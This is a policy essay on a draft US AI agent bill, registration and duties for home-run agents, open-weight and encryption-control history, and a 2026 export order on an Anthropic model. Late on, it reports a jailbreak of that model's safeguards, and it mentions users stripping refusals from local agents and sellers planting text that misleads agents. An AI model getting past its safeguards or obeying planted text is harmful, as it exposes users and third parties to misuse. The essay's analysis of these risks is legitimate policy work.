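The draft expressly covers home users by defining an agent provider to include "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". A home user would be both customer and provider, and would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agent could use a large platform's interface.

Whether this clause survived into the introduced bill is unconfirmed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed the introduced bill and found that it assumes consumers will get their agents from third-party providers. The firm's analysis does not mention people who run their own. The bill could make that assumption and still contain the clause, so the analysis doesn't show that Warner removed it. The draft and the introduced bill are both 25 pages long, which is at most weak evidence that the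 text changed little.

The clause gives home users a way to use the new right, though it comes with duties written for companies. Without the clause, they would have to argue that an individual fits the general part of the definition, an "entity that operates" an agent. If that argument failed, only people who obtained an agent from somebody else could use the right.

Even with the clause, the draft's wording is inconsistent. The right of delegation covers agents "offered by" a provider, while the duty to register covers agents "operated or offered by" one. The home user operates an agent but doesn't offer it to anyone. Read literally, the draft could require them to register without clearly giving them the right that registration is meant to secure. Warner probably did not intend this, since the separate duty on platforms to maintain an interface isn't limited to agents "offered by" a provider.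 But a platform that wanted to keep self-run agents out could exploit the wording.

Registration might be easy. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, so a home user would only have to declare that they met the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires registration before the agent uses the interface, but not a completed evaluation, so the agent could apparently start work at once. The FTC could also set special terms for particular kinds of business, taking account of privacy, financial security and personal safety, so an agent that moves money might face stricter terms than one that buys household goods.

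The evaluation, like certification in general, suits companies better than individuals, because each home user would need a separate one. If 100,000 people registered self-run agents at the same time, officials and certification bodies would have to evaluate about 555 a day to meet the deadline. Many of the agents would have changed by then, so in practice the FTC would have to treat the evaluations as checks on a person's identity and declaration. Those checks would still give a platform someone to hold responsible.

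Certification is a separate, optional step. The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and assess providers periodically. A certificate in good standing would create a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC would need evidence to rebut. *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* (Biometric Update) points out that the certificate would not be an absolute safe harbour.

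No agent provider or large platform could own a certification body or supply most of its revenue, but three providers could still each supply a third. The draft does not make certification a condition of access, so a certificate would mostly be an expense for the home user. The presumption would be much more useful to a large company facing an FTC investigation.

### Duties to oneself

In return for access, agents would owe their users duties like those of a fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, who must put the client's interests first. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) justifies these duties on the grounds that such agents can access email, shopping accounts and credit cards. That makes sense when a company runs the agent, because the company might profit from steering its customers towards worse deals, but people who run their own agents at home would owe the duties to themselves.

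| Duty in the June draft | Effect on the home user |
|---|---|
| Reasonably safeguard the user's data | Must secure their own agent |
| Avoid self-dealing, foreseeable harm to the user and departures from the user's directions | Must run an agent that refuses some of their orders |
| Use data only for the delegated service, never for advertising, profiling or sale | Could not have the agent sell their own shopping history |
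| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | Must hold a hobby project to that standard |
| Keep real-time records and show them to the user on request | Must keep logs for themselves, but may order the agent to delete them |
| Pass authority to another company's AI system only with the user's consent, and only if the same duties bind that system | May have trouble using a rented model |

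Most of these duties would change little in practice, since nobody is likely to complain to the FTC about their own logs, but the ban on foreseeable harm is different. Suppose the home user tells the agent to spend their savings on a reckless purchase. Obeying would cause a foreseeable harm, and the draft does not let users waive the duty by consent, so the agent would have to refuse. That may be a reasonable requirement for a product sold to the public, but it conflicts with the purpose of a self-run agent, and the home user could remove the refusal anyway.

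The limit on passing authority to others could affect the many OpenClaw users who rent a model. If sending a task to a model company counts as transferring authority to its AI system, the company must be bound by the same duties, including the ban on keeping the data for secondary commercial purposes, and it might not accept them. The home user could reply that the model only produces text and that their own software takes the actions. A person who runs the model at home would avoid the question.

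The penalties are also designed for companies. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a provider that harmed a million customers would have committed a million violations, while the home user's agent has only one user to harm. Deregistration is a more realistic threat to the home user. One clause would have the FTC write rules for deregistering a provider whose agent "has violated" a duty, while another attributes violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". Under the first clause alone, the home user might lose access over a single mistake that hurt nobody else.

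None of the listed duties protects the shop, the seller or a stranger. Under the record-keeping duty, for example, a user who is also the operator can order the agent to delete everything, and an investigator would have to rely on the platform's logs. Davis Wright Tremaine also finds that the introduced bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, such as when a request to "book a good hotel in New York" produces a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The June draft leaves it to a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government.

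Warner could therefore exempt people who run agents only for themselves from the duties to users and lose very little. Registration would still give a platform a name, and the platform could still exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud. The exemption would also remove the draft's oddest feature, the government's power to take away people's access to protect them from themselves.

### When a platform could refuse

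A large platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. The platform would also have to set privacy and security standards where a threat to the platform or its users' data made them reasonably necessary, and could refuse agents that did not meet them.

The home user would have protection against an unfair refusal on security grounds. The platform would have to file its standards with the FTC, which would publish them. If the platform refused the agent, it would have to explain the refusal to the home user, report it to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. It could keep the agent out in the meantime. The home user could then appeal, and the FTC could order access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information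 the platform had submitted. None of these steps would apply to a refusal for failure to register.

Platforms could also set reasonable limits on the number of requests and charge for requests beyond them, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. One household's agent should normally stay well below such a limit.

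A platform's security standards are likely to be the harder obstacle. A platform might demand proof that the agent runs in a sandbox or that nobody has altered its software. The home user would have to produce that proof alone and then keep their software unchanged. The FTC could strike down an excessive standard, but only after someone challenged it. Goodman notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which also requires dominant platforms to open up to outside services, has proven difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. A home user would be in a much weaker position than the European Commission to challenge a platform.

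### The separate entrance

The whole bill depends on agents using the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a separate "door" where a platform can impose rules meant for agents and revoke their access. The home user's agent already shops by controlling the user's browser and dealing with the platform as if it were the user, and the firm points out that the bill does not address agents that do this.

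The June draft requires registration to use the interface, but not to use the platform. The summary from Senator Mark Warner's office describes registered agents as the only ones that could access large platforms at all. The stated reason is to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful software, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. If the summary is right, an unregistered agent in a browser would be breaking the rule. Under the draft's wording, however, the bill may not cover that agent at all, because it defines a custodial user agent as one that a user has authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent that works through a browser where the user is already signed in hardly fits that description.

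This gap is convenient for home users and does little damage to Warner's main purpose for the bill, which is to let people use independent agents on big platforms. An agent that goes through the browser does not stop anyone else from using the official access route. The gap is far more serious for anyone who hopes the register will make agents traceable, because the operators with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to keep using the browser.

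Platforms could block browser agents more aggressively and direct them to the interface. The draft forbids interface changes that unreasonably undermine access by authorised agents, but this would not protect an unregistered agent using a browser. If platforms became better at detecting such agents, the interface, though optional, could become the only practical way for agents to use the largest sites, leaving home users with less choice about registering.

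### Objections on auditing and the FTC

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, sympathises with the draft bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet carry it out. Goodman reads the bill as requiring reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to cut an agent off, and better privacy and security controls than exist today. An agent's own explanation of its reasoning is not a reliable record. When several agents interact, investigators may not be able to trace a bad result to any one of them.

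The objection is overstated if it concerns only the record-keeping clause, which requires records of actions, not reasons. Logging which kettle an agent bought and when is easy. But the objection fully applies to the duty of loyalty. Suppose a company's agent chooses a $48 kettle over a similar one at $40. The reason may be a secret deal with the seller or a guess that the customer cared about the brand, and the purchase record looks the same either way. Goodman adds that people's preferences are often mixed or unstated, so an honest wrong guess may be hard to tell from self-dealing.

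The draft gives NIST 180 days to identify open protocols for the missing tools, or to publish model standards where no protocols exist. The tools are limited and revocable delegation credentials, checks of an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and auditable records. They closely match the steps in the kettle purchase, and much of this work could build on OAuth. None of them would reveal an agent's motives. The schedule is also awkward, because platforms would have to publish their interface documentation within 120 days, two months before the standards were due. Goodman does not think that prematurity is fatal, as long as public institutions have the capacity to push the technology forward.

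A home user who runs their own agent needs less auditing of this kind. They can inspect the instructions, and no company with its own interests comes between them and the agent. They still can't see why the model chose one kettle over another, and a seller could still plant text that misleads it. But the secret deal that makes auditing so important for hosted agents is much less likely.

Goodman also warns that parts of the bill, "especially the registration requirement", may rely on more political independence than the FTC now has. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire members of independent agencies, including FTC commissioners. Under the bill, the same agency would write the rules, evaluate registrations, deregister providers and hear appeals. A president could press it to deregister a company that had fallen out of favour, or to be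 lenient with a friend's company.

The draft limits the FTC's discretion a little. Deregistration requires a violation of the listed duties, the reports on refused agents are public, and a certificate from an independent body creates a presumption in the provider's favour. But the FTC chooses which bodies to recognise and can overcome the presumption with evidence, so these checks would not restrain a determined president for long.

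The home user would also give their own name to a federal agency, whereas a company gives only its corporate name. The draft requires personal details to be removed from the published reports on refusals, but not from the register. The Privacy Act, which the draft leaves in force, restricts how federal agencies disclose records about individuals. If the FTC misused its power, a home user would still lose less than under a universal rule. A deregistered agent would lose official access to the largest platforms, but it would still run, and services below the 50 million threshold could still admit it.

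## The case for leaving self-run agents uncertified

Some people think home users should not have to certify or register their agents at all. They object to a rule that applies in advance to everybody, including people who have done nothing wrong. Under their view, a home user who set an agent to defraud a seller would still face the same charge as any other fraudster.

Most arguments for leaving self-run agents uncertified come from related disputes over open-weight models, encryption and crawlers, which are programs that automatically collect web pages. *America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper, 2026), written for the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, appeared on 23 July. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed a day later, with 25 original signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Microsoft (2026)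 published a longer list of more than 250 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and OpenClaw, but not Anthropic. Both documents defend open-weight models, but neither discusses certifying agents. Their arguments therefore have to be extended to agents, and some apply to agents better than others.

### Permission and punishment

One argument against requiring permits is that running a program on one's own computer harms nobody, and the law already forbids the harmful things a person might do with it, such as fraud or breaking into other computers. On this view, a permit would mostly burden harmless people. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which supports "right to compute" laws, imagine a family that needs special approval for a home server or local AI system. They say the state would then be regulating access to computing power instead of harmful conduct.

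Writing for Coin Center, Van Valkenburgh and colleagues concede that open AI will help criminals as well as dissidents. They accept this because they consider concentrated power more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates". They want the state to punish bad conduct after it happens, and they oppose giving governments or companies prior control over everyone's tools.

Unlike encryption, however, an agent acts on other people by writing to strangers, placing orders and making promises. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that the law on human agents covers the person who gives the instructions, the agent, and the outsider who deals with the agent. If the law always favoured the person giving instructions, people could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, and outsiders could never rely on an agent. If the home user's agent agrees to buy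 a second-hand bicycle and the user then finds a cheaper one, the seller has good reason to want to know whose agent it was and whether it had authority to agree.

Supporters can answer that people need no licence to deal with strangers by telephone, although an agent, unlike a telephone, can make offers while its owner is asleep. The seller's interest justifies some rule for when an agent deals with somebody else, but not a permit for an agent that only sorts the home user's files.

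Punishing conduct also requires finding the person responsible. The open-weights letter concedes that modified models are "difficult to trace or reverse". If a fraud brings in $1,000 and the police catch one fraudster in a hundred, the fine must exceed $100,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. Registration is meant to raise the chance of catching offenders, so that penalties can stay reasonable. But fraudsters are unlikely to register, and the banks, shops and hosting companies that would have to check registrations already hold names and payment details. The value of a register therefore depends on how often investigators can trace an operator without one.

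Sometimes the operator neither wanted nor foresaw the harm, so there is no misconduct to punish. Supporters could accept strict liability for such cases, since it also applies only after the harm, but a victim would still have to find the operator.

### Laws that protect private computing

Montana wrote the argument from permission into law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Those resources include hardware, software and machine learning, so the Act covers both OpenClaw and the computer it runs on. The Act also expressly counts a "test" or "permit" as a government action. If Montana or one of its counties required a certificate for running an agent at home, it would probably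 have to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its purpose.

The Act binds only state and local bodies, so a shop or bank in Montana can still require an agent to have a credential. It doesn't change federal law, so it would be no defence against a duty to register with the FTC. It also lists "addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public" as a compelling interest, which would help the state defend a law requiring agents to disclose that they are AIs.

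Barkley and Chinault describe similar bills in Ohio and South Carolina. New Hampshire's bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo reports that critics warn such laws could mainly benefit large corporations. It also notes that Montana's text nearly matches a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts legislation for state lawmakers. The Act's wording partly supports the critics' warning, because it covers "infrastructure" and "platforms" as well as home computers.

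California has taken a narrower approach that protects people who publish software. A 2025 law requires operating-system providers to ask for users' ages at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Slater explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) that some volunteer-run Linux projects have no central accounts in which to do this. Legislators therefore revised the law to exclude distributors whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software. LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) lists a final Assembly vote of 69 to 0.

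Slater concludes that duties should follow a person's actual knowledge and control, and explicitly rejects a general exemption for open software. This principle would spare the OpenClaw Foundation, which cannot see or stop what the home user's agent does, but not the home user, who controls the agent completely. Coin Center's essay also argues that accountability should follow power, and uses this to defend developers who have no control over what others do with their code. That defense does not extend to the operator of a self-run agent, who does have that control.

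### Censors and cartels

Whoever decides which agents are acceptable can use that power for other purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, raises this objection to Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard. The standard would have automated programs sign their requests with a private key so that websites can recognise them. EFF supports protecting sites from bots that overload them, but warns that sites could use the signatures to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. According to EFF, sites have already excluded critics, as when Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation there.

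A certifier could also protect established companies from newcomers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made this charge about proposed scrutiny of open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) says closed-model companies stand to benefit from that scrutiny. For agents, the concern centres on Cloudflare, a company that handles and filters traffic for many websites. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* describes the company's plan for an index of agents that it would verify and approve. Agent Community argues that new agents will start at a disadvantage if the signal that websites accept depends on one network's registry. A home user can go elsewhere if one shop refuses their agent, but not if thousands of shops rely on the same list.

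Cloudflare has proposed a registry format that would let anyone publish a list of web addresses where sites could collect agents' public keys. Any site could import any of these competing lists. This would weaken a cartel, but only if the big sites accepted more than one or two lists. Similarly, anyone can start issuing web certificates, but the certificates are useless until browser makers trust the issuer.

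The Facebook case also shows a weakness in EFF's argument, because Facebook shut the researchers out without any certification scheme. Sites can already refuse most automated visitors, and they may find it easier to admit an honest agent that can identify itself than one that looks like malicious traffic. But competing lists would not help if a government refused certificates to its critics under a compulsory scheme.

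### What a register reveals

An agent's activity shows what its user buys, reads and worries about. If the agent carries the same identifier from site to site, companies can combine their records of that activity. EFF has made the privacy argument against New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which the legislature passed in June 2026. The law firm Clark Hill (2026) expected the governor to wait until after the November election to act on the bill.

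EFF says the bill would make it illegal to crawl news sites without revealing who runs the crawler and every possible future use of the data. Websites could also get court orders to identify operators without having to show evidence of lawbreaking. The New York State Senate summary describes a narrower ban on stealth crawlers that burden a news site or cause it economic harm. Even this narrower ban might cover a home user's agent that reads articles and skips the advertisements.

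Anonymity can also be necessary for investigations. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. It presented its crawlers as ordinary Firefox browsers, so its reporters saw roughly what customers saw. If the crawlers had been identifiable, Amazon could have blocked them or shown them different results. The Internet Archive (2026) makes a similar case for libraries and security researchers.

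Publishers have a real grievance, however. New York news organisations that backed the bill say that more than half the traffic at some news sites is non-human and that it raises their costs, CNHI reports. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* adds that publishers can't tell who is taking their content or why, because these crawlers imitate human visitors. EFF replies that the technical problem is excessive crawling, which sites can limit without making operators identify themselves. Limits would help with server load but do little about lost advertising, and operators can evade them by spreading requests across thousands of addresses.

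Better design could reduce what an identity mark reveals. Cloudflare says its method for registering business customers' keys does not identify individual users. But a home user who signs with their own key is the only person using it, so they can't blend in with other customers. Their software could create a new key for each site, but the site would learn very little from it. If a registry could trace the keys to a person, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose, the dispute would be about who could identify the operator and on what evidence. A registry that revealed names on request would give the home user little protection.

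### Whom the agent serves

Whoever can rewrite an agent's instructions can decide whose interests it serves. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a model cannot be both a user's trusted agent and a system optimised for a platform's profit, and that people should own and control their agents. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a platform secretly instructs a shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when those sellers charge more.

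Governments can also interfere. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues say foreign companies are reluctant to depend on American models because the US government can cut off their access. The companies would prefer models with no "kill switch".

Loyalty is a reason to reject certification only if certification gives someone other than the user control over the agent. Entering a name in a register doesn't give anyone that control, but a certificate might if it required automatic updates or a remote shutdown, or if it lapsed whenever the user edited the agent's instructions.

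People who run their own agents can't be sure those agents will act in their interests. They control the software, but they didn't train the model and can't easily see what preferences training left in it. Coin Center's own essay says that the most advanced open-weight models come from China and will carry the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Users do have some protection, because they can replace the model and its maker can't alter the copy they downloaded.

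An agent can also be too loyal to its user. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit their users. Human agents have the same obligation, which stops people from profiting by delegating harmful work. A company can build this refusal into a hosted agent and keep it there, but a user who runs an agent at home can try to remove it. Full control protects that user from a disloyal company but leaves other people less protected from what the user might do with the agent.

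### Attackers, defenders and the Clipper chip

Coin Center draws a separate security argument from the Clipper chip. Criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption that the American government could read when they could get strong encryption elsewhere. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues expect that attackers will likewise ignore AI safety rules that defenders obey, and that the restricted tool will eventually lose. They call such rules "friendly fire". Their example is the Hugging Face investigation, in which commercial models refused to process the attack code and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

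Stout (2026) also argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that $200-a-month subscriptions to leading models cost too much to protect the billions of devices that need protection, but that cheap local models could check for phishing and review logs on that scale.

The Clipper parallel fits rules that limit what an agent can do much better than rules that only require registration. The chip had a weakness built into it, and a certificate that required agents to refuse all attack code would similarly hamper a security team. A hospital could register its agent and still use it to study malware.

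Anthropic disputes that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days, so the balance may well differ between computer security and biology. Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable ones. This rule would apply to developers before release, not to home users.

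### Where supporters disagree

Cloudflare, Block and Browserbase signed the letter defending open weights, and they also support Web Bot Auth, which lets agents identify themselves by signing their requests. Block makes Goose, open-source agent software that runs locally. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, Block engineer Douwe Osinga says that signed requests let websites trust Goose "while preserving what makes it unique". Block evidently thinks that people can run their own agents and still have them identify themselves to websites.

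OpenAI signed too, although Axios had reported two days before the letter appeared that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a position against open models. Signing commits a company to fairly little on agents, because the letter opposes "premature restrictions on open models" but takes no position on what a bank or shop may demand of an agent. Stout wants the companies that sell access to models to police their customers, which would not affect someone running a local model at home.

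*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for a strong presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may send an agent instead, just as they may choose their own browser, provided the agent is "appropriately authenticated". EFF comes closest to rejecting identity marks altogether, but its case rests on programs that read public web pages, and none of its examples involves an anonymous agent moving money out of a bank account.

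## Whether governments can stop software from spreading

For decades the United States tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. People who wanted it could get it almost anywhere, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software, which for years was often weak.

### Encryption on the munitions list

Until the 1990s, American law treated nearly all encryption as a weapon. The State Department kept it on the United States Munitions List, so exporters had to register with the government and obtain a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on these decisions. Courts could not review the listing of an item, and officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could already get an equivalent elsewhere. No law restricted the encryption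 that Americans used at home, but giving encryption software to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 a federal grand jury in California began investigating whether this had broken export laws. Prosecutors closed the case in early 1996 without charging Zimmermann. The investigation left him with a significant legal bill, according to the University of Florida's *Cryptology*, but it did not remove PGP from foreign computers.

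Activists then found a way to export later versions legally. The State Department let books of encryption source code leave the country, although it classified a floppy disk with the same code as a munition. MIT Press published the PGP source code as a book in 1995. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, described rebuilding the program at the University of Bremen by scanning the pages. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but Hortmann observed that international book distributors seemed to ignore the warning.

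In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of PGP 5.0. Activists took the 12 volumes, 6,000 pages in total, to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Scanning software misreads some characters, and one wrong character can break a program, so about 80 volunteers proofread the scanned text. In August, about two months after the books came out, Antonomasia (1997) reported in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the code had compiled into a working program. According to the memoir *The History of Code is Free Speech*, the company had feared an FBI raid and told its developers to take their computers home every night. An export official eventually conceded that selling a book was legal.

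### What a 40-bit key could protect

The government did let companies export weaker commercial encryption, generally with keys of up to 40 bits. A bit is either 0 or 1, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits give about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper with no better method can try every key until one turns the message into readable text.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find a 40-bit key of the kind used in the export version of Netscape's browser, using about 120 workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. The machines tested roughly 100 billion keys an hour, enough to try every 40-bit key in 11 hours. Trying every 56-bit key at that rate would have taken about 82 years, because there are 65,536 times as many.

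By July 1998, EFF had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, so 56 bits were not enough either. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key, the length in Netscape's American version, would have taken it around 100 billion billion years. The export limit therefore let a student read within a day a message that a 128-bit key would have protected from anyone guessing keys.

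### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in late 1996. The new policy was looser and let companies export products with keys of any length if the products included key recovery, a form of key escrow. Companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery only if they agreed to develop a recovery system within two years. Few people had wanted the Clipper chip, so the government was now offering companies access to foreign markets in exchange for building in a similar feature.

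The administration dropped this condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products of any key length, after a technical review, to every country except seven that it accused of supporting terrorism. By then American companies had complained for years about losing sales to foreign rivals, and a federal appeals court had ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged the controls as a restraint on speech.

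The rules of 2000 also let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for code that uses standard, published methods. Developers who publish code with non-standard cryptography must still email the department and the NSA.

The remaining rule for open-source encryption is a very light form of registration, in which the developer discloses where the code is and nobody has to test or approve it. Open-source encryption has thrived under this rule, which shows that a duty to register need not drive out free software. But the duty falls on the publisher, who acts once and in public. It has never applied to the millions of people who run the code, whereas a register of agents would.

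### Whether the controls worked

The supply of foreign encryption products grew steadily under the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A small free program called Fortify could also give the export version of Netscape's browser strong encryption, much as people now strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The controls therefore could not keep encryption from foreign criminals willing to spend an evening looking for it.

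US export rules on encryption had a large effect on people who did not seek out stronger software. The rules weakened the encryption that Americans used at home, although no law restricted domestic use. The Congressional Research Service records the computer industry's complaint that making separate products for the domestic and foreign markets was impracticable. A company that wanted to sell one product everywhere had to build it to the export limit. Netscape did offer two versions, but Americans had to confirm that they were eligible for the strong one, and many took the export version instead.

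Some of the damage from the export rules outlasted them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. Software makers in the 1990s included weak "export" methods so that foreign browsers could connect, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone between the browser and the website could change the browser's opening request to specify the export method. The website replied with a 512-bit RSA key, which several major browsers accepted because of a flaw.

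A 512-bit number has only about 155 digits. The researchers could factor one to get the private key in roughly seven hours, using about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it once and read many connections. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates still accepted the export method. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's own public website.

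Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so even a browser without the flaw that FREAK exploited could be attacked. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, 15 years after the government had lifted the limit.

The controls failed to keep strong encryption away from capable opponents, but they kept ordinary traffic readable for much of a decade, which may have been the NSA's main aim. That only required most people to accept the default. A certification rule for AI agents could have a similar effect. Companies would build their products to comply, most people would use those products, and OpenClaw enthusiasts would carry on as before. FREAK is a reason to be careful about what such a rule requires. If the law made every agent accept shutdown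 commands from outside, for example, old copies would still accept them after the law was gone, and an attacker might learn to send them.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The American government considered restricting open-weight models before it had restricted any model. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time but recommended keeping the option open for future models.

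In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced export controls on closed weights only. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the plan in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The plan would require a licence to send closed weights abroad if training the model had taken at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could send them to most places without a licence, but not to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

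Open-weight models were exempt from the controls. So were closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they were above the threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the limit would rise as developers published larger models. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the controls would no longer cover the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, since there would be little point in guarding them.

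Under the exemption, an American developer would have needed a licence to send powerful weights to a single company in China, but could have published the same weights for everyone, including that company, without a licence. The government had accepted a similar inconsistency with PGP, when it controlled exports of the program on disk but not in a printed book that anyone could scan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody found out how well it would work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

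### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first American export control to take effect on an AI model came on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026).

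Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company had reason to play down the danger, but the government's letter contained no evidence to weigh against the company's account.

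Lutnick had restricted only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic cut off every customer that day. The order applied to foreigners wherever they were, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a German student in Boston. An account normally shows an email address and a payment card, neither of which reveals citizenship. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees could use the models indirectly, through internal tools and autonomous agents that companies had built with them. If a thousand employees share one access key, Anthropic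 cannot tell from the key which of them is using the model.

An American home user who had connected OpenClaw to Fable would also have lost access to the model and had to switch to an older Anthropic model or an open-weight one.

On 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked the Commerce Department in a letter what criteria it would use to restore access. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick said this came after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government. Within 18 days, officials had used their power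 over access to obtain promises about safety.

The government's legal authority to switch off Fable was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights. The Commerce Department had long classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It could argue that providing answers releases the technology because foreign rivals might train their own models on them, but that would stretch the meaning of "release" a long way. Giving access to the weights probably would count as a release. However, the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government has a clear claim over weights that pass privately between companies but a poor one over weights that anybody can download. It still managed to switch off Fable in a few hours because Anthropic was willing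 and able to comply.

### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded model

Anthropic could end everyone's access to Fable by refusing their requests. It didn't have to find the customers or change anything on their machines.

People can run a downloaded model offline on their own computers. The developer doesn't receive their requests, so it can't refuse them, and it usually doesn't know that the copy exists. If a government made the developer delete the original, new users would have to find the file elsewhere, but existing copies would still work. To remove the model completely, the government would have to find and erase every copy, including those on spare drives and in other countries. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists the fact that weights can't be recalled among the main risks of open-weight models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that even tracking their spread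 is difficult.

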